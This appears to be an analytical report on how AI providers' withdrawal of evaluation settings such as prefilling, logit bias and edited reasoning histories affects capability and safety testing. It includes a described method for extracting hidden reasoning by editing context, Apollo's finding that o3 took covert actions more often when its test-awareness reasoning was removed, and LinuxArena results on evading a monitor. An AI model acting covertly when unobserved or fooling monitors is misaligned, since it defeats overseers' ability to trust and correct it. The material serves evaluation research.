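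Prefilling conflicts with reasoning because a prefilled answer skips the reasoning trace. Anthropic's prefilling guide used to warn that prefilling didn't work with extended thinking, its name for a longer reasoning mode. Claude 4.5 and earlier models now accept requests for both, but the interface treats thinking as off and returns no error message. An evaluator who prefills Opus 4.5 with thinking enabled is therefore testing it without reasoning.

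On the newest models, the conflict is unavoidable because thinking can't be turned off. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists this as a change from Opus 5, on which developers could disable thinking at all but the two highest effort levels. But Opus 5 doesn't accept prefills even when thinking is off. The conflict may have influenced Anthropic's general policy, but it doesn't require banning prefills on every newer model.

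Providers also want to keep the reasoning private, and they have been more open about this. When the Claude 4 models began returning summaries instead of full traces, Anthropic said the purpose was "preventing misuse" while keeping the benefits of reasoning. Starting with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the interface never returns the raw trace, although developers can still ask for a summary. A prefill could in principle expose some reasoning by starting the visible answer with a tag that prompts the model to write its reasoning there. In its migration advice, Anthropic hasn't cited this as a reason for removing prefills.

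A setting can also be missing because of a fault. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose requests had begun to fail asked whether OpenAI had dropped log-probabilities. Others found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 still returned a log-probability for the chosen token, but that asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives. One user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

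The type of error can help show whether a restriction is deliberate. Users in the thread quoted two messages that indicate a deliberate restriction, one for accounts without permission and another for reasoning models that don't support log-probabilities at all. The server error in this case came only with a suggestion to try again or contact OpenAI. An evaluator who gets such an error should retry and vary the request before concluding that the provider has withdrawn the setting.

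### Distillation and preserved thinking

Anthropic has explained in detail a restriction called "preserved thinking", which it introduced between August and November 2026. The restriction stops users from changing the text before a reasoning trace and then reusing the trace. It is meant to hinder distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* describes unauthorised distillation as an industrial-scale activity that often involves thousands of fake accounts.

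The restriction makes sense only given how Claude receives the history of a conversation. By default, the interface keeps no record between requests, so the developer sends the whole history each time. This includes Claude's earlier reasoning, in encrypted "thinking blocks" that Claude can read but the developer can't. This let a user edit the conversation before a block so that Claude would print the hidden reasoning in its visible answer.

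The interface now checks each block against the system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and the request fails if any of these have changed. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, but Claude then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, specifies that a block depends on what came before it, so an evaluator can still add new messages or change a message that comes after the last block.

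Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first, where it saw the most abuse related to distillation:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Accounts whose edited requests fail by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 |
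| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | All |

Claude Mythos 5.1, which was available only to approved customers, didn't have the check. This exception fits the stated purpose, since approved customers are unlikely to be using fake accounts. Anthropic dropped the exception with Mythos 5.2.

The check can't stop a user from adding a new message that asks for the reasoning, because an addition leaves the earlier text unchanged. As another safeguard, since June 2026 Claude Fable 5 and some later models may refuse such a request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". In September, Anthropic began charging for these refusals again, even when they come before any output, saying that it measures few false positives in this category. False positives may be rare among ordinary customers, but researchers who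 study how a model's reasoning relates to its answers are more likely than most to send requests that look like extraction.

On several of the newest models, including Fable 5.2, a thinking block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. Anthropic's reasons are that people who share a transcript may not realise the encrypted blocks contain private information, and that distillers could otherwise move their collected transcripts to a new account after a ban.

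Anthropic's safety argument is that a distilled model can gain abilities such as skill at cyberattacks without the original's safeguards. This is reasonable, but the policy also protects the company from cheaper competitors. Either motive would lead to the same restriction, so readers can't tell from the published explanation which mattered more. Anthropic gives no figures for how much distillation the check has prevented. The check makes copying harder, which is all Anthropic claims, but a distiller can still train on Claude's visible answers.

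Anthropic accepts that editing earlier context has legitimate uses, such as summarising a long conversation, adding reminders or changing the available tools, and it has built replacements for all three. None of these replacements restores researchers' ability to change one thing before a trace while keeping the trace the same.

Suppose an evaluator has run ten turns of a simulated cyberattack and wants to know whether a different system prompt would change the eleventh. On Fable 5.2, the evaluator can't swap the prompt and keep the reasoning from the first ten turns. If the evaluator swaps the prompt and removes the reasoning, either change could affect the eleventh turn. Starting again under the new prompt produces different first ten turns. Adding a system message before the eleventh turn keeps the history intact, but it tests the effect of changing the instructions partway through rather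 than having them from the start.

The account rule also makes it harder for one research team to check another's work. If one team publishes a transcript and an unrelated team continues it, the interface drops the hidden reasoning without reporting an error, so the second team tests a model that is missing part of its earlier reasoning.

The loss is smaller than it would be for an open model, because outsiders could never read or rewrite the encrypted reasoning. Tests in which the model answers one question at a time aren't affected, since they contain no earlier trace. The restriction matters mostly for tests of agents, in which a model works through many steps.

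### Restricting access without removing a setting

Misuse, leakage and distillation are problems with unknown users, so they don't justify withholding a setting from everyone. Anthropic already verifies organisations before giving them Mythos models. Researchers can also use its External Researcher Access Program to request continued access to retired models, including Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. That could keep prefilling available on older models that supported it, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to prefill a current model.

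A provider could extend such a programme to prefills, logit bias and edited reasoning histories on its newest models. It would have to check applicants and watch for leaked credentials, and it would still be trusting outsiders with a way to bypass some of its safeguards. It already takes a similar risk when it gives approved customers a version of a model with weaker protections.

A simpler compromise would be to let every customer choose from a short list of neutral openings, such as "The correct option is:". These can fix an answer's format without committing the model to a harmful task. On models that always reason first, the provider would have to insert the opening after the reasoning trace. Neutral openings would be of little use for drawing out abilities that a model withholds. Evaluators need to write their own openings for that, and only Anthropic can do so on its current flagship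 models.

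## What happens to results when a setting is withdrawn

Suppose a model scores 60% on a bare test, with no prefill and no added instructions, and 75% with a prefill. If the provider stops accepting prefills, the evaluator doesn't necessarily lose 15 points. An instruction in the system prompt might bring the score to 73%, and the loss would then be only 2 points. This loss is the removal effect, the best score with the setting minus the best score with whatever remains:

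$$R = S_{\text{setting}} - S_{\text{remaining}}$$

Testers can still run a bare test after a setting is withdrawn, so the removal effect can't exceed the setting's gain over a bare test. The effect is smaller if a substitute recovers some of that gain, and negative if the substitute works better than the setting did.

Published results usually show how much a setting raises scores over a bare test. Claude 2.1's score on the hidden-sentence test, for example, rose from 27% to 98%. Withdrawing the setting could have lowered the score by far less than 71 points, because asking the model in the user's message to quote the most relevant sentence first might have produced much of the same improvement.

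How much a removal effect matters depends on the purpose of the test. The lower score is a fair estimate of what customers can get from the hosted model, because they lose the setting too. But it underestimates what the model can do, which matters if someone steals the weights or finds another way to draw out the same ability.

### How much an instruction recovers

The best available estimate comes from a third condition in the multiple-choice experiment by Cappelletti and colleagues. Besides the bare and prefilled tests, they ran one in which they added "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt. The grader used first-token scoring in all three. The results on MMLU were as follows, with the last three columns calculated from the published scores:

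| Model | Bare (%) | Instruction (%) | Prefill (%) | Gain from prefill (points) | Removal effect (points) | Share of gain the instruction recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 38.2 | 1.9 | 95% |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.9 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11% |
| Ministral-8B | 62.1 | 57.0 | 63.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | None |
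| Zephyr-7B | 57.5 | 55.9 | 58.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | None |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 66.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

The average gain is 7.2 points, while the average loss from removing prefilling is 2.0. Most of the difference comes from Gemma-2-9B, which had the largest gain by far but would lose less than 2 points without prefilling. Llama would lose the most, because the instruction hardly helped it.

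The instruction lowered the score for half of the models, so the bare test was the best option left for them. On Mistral-Nemo, an evaluator who switched to the instruction without checking would lose 7.9 points, compared with 0.9 for the bare test.

The effect also varies between tests. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, Mistral-Nemo scored 51.6% with neither the instruction nor the prefill, 52.6% with the instruction and 76.4% with the prefill. The removal effect, which is the difference between the last two scores, was 23.8 points. On OpenBookQA, Phi-4 scored slightly higher with the instruction (91.4%) than with the prefill (90.0%).

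Two of the 14 benchmarks look unreliable for this purpose. On MathQA, the score with the instruction is within 0.1 points of the bare score for all eight models, so the instruction may never have reached them. On ARC-Easy, six of the eight models scored more than 11 points lower with the instruction. Five of those six lost less than 3 points or gained on ARC-Challenge, which has the same format, so the ARC-Easy drop may come from a fault in the experiment.

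### Why the strongest models may behave differently

These recovery shares probably underestimate how well an instruction works on today's best models, which follow format instructions much more reliably than the eight small models in the experiment. First-token scoring also exaggerates the loss, because an evaluator testing a hosted model usually reads the whole answer, so an introduction before the letter doesn't affect the score. In the same study, free-form answers sorted by a second model often scored about as well as prefilled first tokens. That method needs no prefill, but it takes more computing power.

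The estimate could be too optimistic where a model refuses to answer. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the prefill mostly makes answers readable, and an instruction can do the same. On questions about dangerous topics, a prefill may instead raise $P(\text{attempts})$, while an instruction to answer with one letter may not prevent a refusal. Recent models produce few formatting errors but many refusals, so evaluators can't use a recovery share of 95% on MMLU to predict the share on a test of, say, hazardous chemistry.

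### What the substitutes reproduce

Structured outputs replace a prefill well when it was used only to set the answer format. The evaluator writes a schema that permits only A, B, C or D. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs*, the restriction doesn't apply to the model's thinking. The model can therefore reason before giving a readable answer, which it can't do when the visible answer is prefilled. On questions that need working out, withdrawing the prefill may well raise scores.

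When an evaluator uses a schema, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the format, so a test with a schema differs from one with a prefill in the model's instructions as well as its permitted tokens. Refusals override the schema, but the request still counts as successful, so grading software that checks only for errors may mark a refusal as a wrong answer. The capitalisation of permitted values can also vary, so the grader should ignore it. Amazon's newer service for Claude doesn't offer structured outputs, so an evaluator who uses it has to rely on instructions.

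A schema can put fixed words into the answer through a field with a constant value, and required fields keep their order. An evaluator could make the first field read "The most relevant sentence is:" and leave the second for the model to fill in. This resembles the prefill for Claude 2.1, but the model may treat a fixed field as a label rather than the start of its own sentence. An evaluator would have to test whether it raises scores as the prefill did.

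An evaluator can use the system prompt to ask the model to give evidence before its answer or to skip the introduction, but can't use it to find out how the model would continue from an opening it would never write on its own.

Invented earlier turns come closer to that, since the evaluator can attribute any complete message to the model. For capability tests, the most useful version is probably a few earlier questions that the model appears to have answered with single letters. These set a pattern without revealing anything about the current question, although they may teach the model something about the test. An invented turn is weaker than a prefill at committing the model to a position. In the preference experiment by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 turned away from about 33% of invented earlier turns that opposed its preference, compared with 19% of prefilled openings.

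There is no publicly available substitute for prefilling a closed model's reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues worked around this on Claude Opus 4.5 by prefilling the visible answer with the reasoning, but that method fails on newer Claude models, which don't accept prefills.

When a provider withdraws logit bias, the loss is small for forced-choice tests, because a schema that allows only four letters also restricts the model's answer. The loss can be large for tests that measure hidden confidence. In the experiments by Plaud and colleagues, asking Llama 3.1 to state its confidence in words was a very poor substitute. Repeated sampling would work better, but the evaluator needs many answers to each question.

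### Comparisons between generations

Providers usually withdraw a setting when they release a new model, so the change in method and the change in model happen together. Suppose an evaluator tested the old model with a prefill and tests the new one with a substitute. The difference between the two scores is

$$S_{\text{new, substitute}} - S_{\text{old, prefill}} = \left(S_{\text{new, substitute}} - S_{\text{old, substitute}}\right) - R_{\text{old}}$$

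where $R_{\text{old}}$ is the removal effect on the old model, assuming that the substitute is its best remaining option. The comparison therefore understates the new model's progress by that amount.

The two Gemma models, which belong to successive generations, show how much the method can matter. On MMLU, the newer one comes out ahead or behind depending on how the evaluator tests each of them:

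| Method for Gemma-7B | Method for Gemma-2-9B | Apparent change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Prefill | +19.7 |
| Instruction | Instruction | +22.1 |
| Prefill | Instruction | +17.8 |
| Bare | Bare | −12.0 |
| Prefill | Bare | −18.5 |

The third row is the second row minus 4.3 points, the removal effect for Gemma-7B. The fourth row shows that using the same method on both models isn't enough if the method suits only one of them. On the bare test, Gemma-2-9B would look worse than its predecessor, Gemma-7B, although it did far better whenever the evaluator fixed the format.

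An evaluator can correct a mixed comparison by retesting the old model with the substitute, but only while the provider still offers that model. Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms. Anyone with a long series of prefilled scores should therefore test the older models with the substitutes before providers retire those models.

Withdrawing a setting also limits which models researchers can study. Wang and colleagues found their models through OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, and could use only those that accepted prefills. Four of the paper's six authors work at AISI, which tests unreleased models, yet this study depended on what the public interfaces allowed. Claude Opus 4.6 appears only in the experiments with complete earlier turns. In one of these, it was the best of 14 models at telling replaced turns from original ones.

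The models that still accept prefills are mostly older or open. If the ability to detect prefills grows with each generation, as Opus 4.6's result hints, studies limited to these models will underestimate that ability in the newest models.

### What outside evaluators received

Developers may give the evaluators they choose access that customers don't have. The public accounts from 2026 describe several kinds of such access, but not answer prefilling.

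METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In its summary, METR (2026) reports having 10 business days of interface access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Ordinary customers never see this model's raw reasoning, but METR's access lasted only half the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest access level. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, METR (2026) again reports interface access and some information from Anthropic. METR did both evaluations under unpaid agreements, and Anthropic could review and edit the summaries before METR approved the final text.

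Some evaluators also get a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that outside testers may receive versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. A version without this training works better than a prefill for avoiding refusals. There is no inserted text for the model to detect or resist, and the model keeps cooperating throughout a long task, whereas a prefill controls only the start of one answer. An evaluator with such a version may lose almost nothing when prefilling is withdrawn. The remaining risk is that the different training has also slightly changed the model's abilities.

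The clearest case of outsiders influencing a closed model's own words involves its reasoning. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a joint project with OpenAI on the reasoning model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Without permission to edit the reasoning, the researchers would have seen only the 13.2% rate in the first comparison. A more realistic test might have revealed some of the difference, but it couldn't have isolated the cause as directly.

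Apollo argues that if a developer's own evaluation relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the developer shows that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This rule would cover prefilling, though Apollo doesn't name it. It also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, because only the developer can measure how much withdrawing a setting changes its newest model's results. The obvious objection is that a leaked account with these permissions could help people get around safeguards. Apollo suggests isolated testing environments to address this but leaves the details to later research.

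Special access can also end without much explanation. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI tested Mythos 5 but didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations after an incident, but eWeek found no clear reason for treating the two models differently. A series of results that depends on special access can therefore be interrupted, just like one that depends on a public setting.

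### Prefill tests that developers still report

Anthropic has continued to use prefills in its own tests since withdrawing them from customers. The April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes an audit in which one model investigates another. The investigator can invent tool results, write the tested model's system prompt and prefill its turns. The September card describes the same permissions. Other developers also rely on inserted text, and Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 as an example.

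Outsiders can still repeat part of Anthropic's test. The published measure, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", covers harmful behaviour after the investigator has inserted complete turns in the model's voice, which customers can still do. Both cards distinguish full-turn prefill from the "more powerful" partial-turn prefill, in which the model must finish an incomplete message, and which isn't generally available for Opus 4.6 and later models. The slight regression Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 5 probably comes from the full-turn measure too, in which case outsiders can check at least part of it.

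Outsiders can't reproduce the published scores exactly. Some of the September investigations also prefilled Mythos 5.1's thinking, which Anthropic says commercial users can't do. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5 but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, and an outsider can't tell how much the altered thinking contributed. Anthropic also hasn't published most of its scenarios, to keep them out of training data, where they could help future models recognise the test. It has released a similar open-source tool, Petri, which outsiders could use for a comparable audit with full turns.

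Even Anthropic's own scores aren't directly comparable from one card to the next. Anthropic ran about 2,300 investigations for each model in the April audit and about 4,100 in the September audit, and the two audits used different investigator models. Comparisons within the September card are sounder, because Anthropic ran the older models through the same audit.

These tests measure a model's behavior rather than its capabilities, but they show that Anthropic could measure how withdrawing the setting affects its latest models' capability scores, because it still has access to the setting.

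### An experiment that would measure the effect

Outsiders could run a smaller version on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepts both prefills and structured outputs, though not in the same request. They would ask each question under five conditions: with nothing added, with a prefill, with an instruction in the system prompt, with a schema, and with invented earlier turns. A prefill switches off Haiku's thinking, so the first round should leave thinking off in every condition. A second round could turn it on for the substitutes for the prefill. If a substitute with thinking scores higher than the prefill, an evaluator who only wants the highest score doesn't need prefilling.

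The test should include one set of questions that Haiku answers readily but in the wrong format, and another that it tends to decline. A third set could ask about long documents, half of which don't contain the answer. Without that half, a prefill that makes the model quote something every time would look better than it is. For each set, the evaluator would report the share of questions attempted, of answers that were readable and of answers that were correct, to show which part of the gain the substitutes fail to recover.

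As with system prompts, the evaluator should choose the best substitute on half of the questions and measure the removal effect on the other half. Otherwise, the effect will look too small. The test must also include many questions. If switching from the prefill to the substitute changes the result on 10% of the questions, the standard error with 1,000 questions is $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or 1 percentage point. An effect of 2 points, the average on MMLU, would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 4,000 questions, the standard error falls to half a point.

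Haiku's results wouldn't fully answer the question for Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Anthropic would have to run the prefilled condition on those models or let an evaluator do so, but outsiders can run the other four conditions on most newer models. If the substitutes' scores converged with the bare score in each new generation, that would suggest that format no longer limits the result and that the removal effect on ordinary questions is close to zero.

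### What to disclose about settings

Readers can judge a score only if they know the settings behind it. The September system card reports results on LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Reporting either number without the setting could mislead readers about how well the model evades monitoring.

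An adequate statement can be short, as in this example: "We tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's own interface on 3 December 2026, with thinking off, no system prompt, and the prefill 'The correct option is:' on every question. Any customer can use these settings. The model attempted 98% of the questions, and our software could read 99% of its answers." Evaluators who used a schema should include it and mention that the provider adds its own instructions. If they tried several setups, they should say how many and explain how they chose the one they reported.

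For tests with special access, readers also need to know how long the access lasted, which version of the model the evaluator received and whether the developer could edit the report. METR's summary for Mythos 5.1 covers much of this, and mentions another source of information that METR can't disclose. Evaluators should also list the settings they requested but didn't get. If a developer refused to allow prefilling, a low score might be due to that refusal, but readers can consider this only if the report mentions it.
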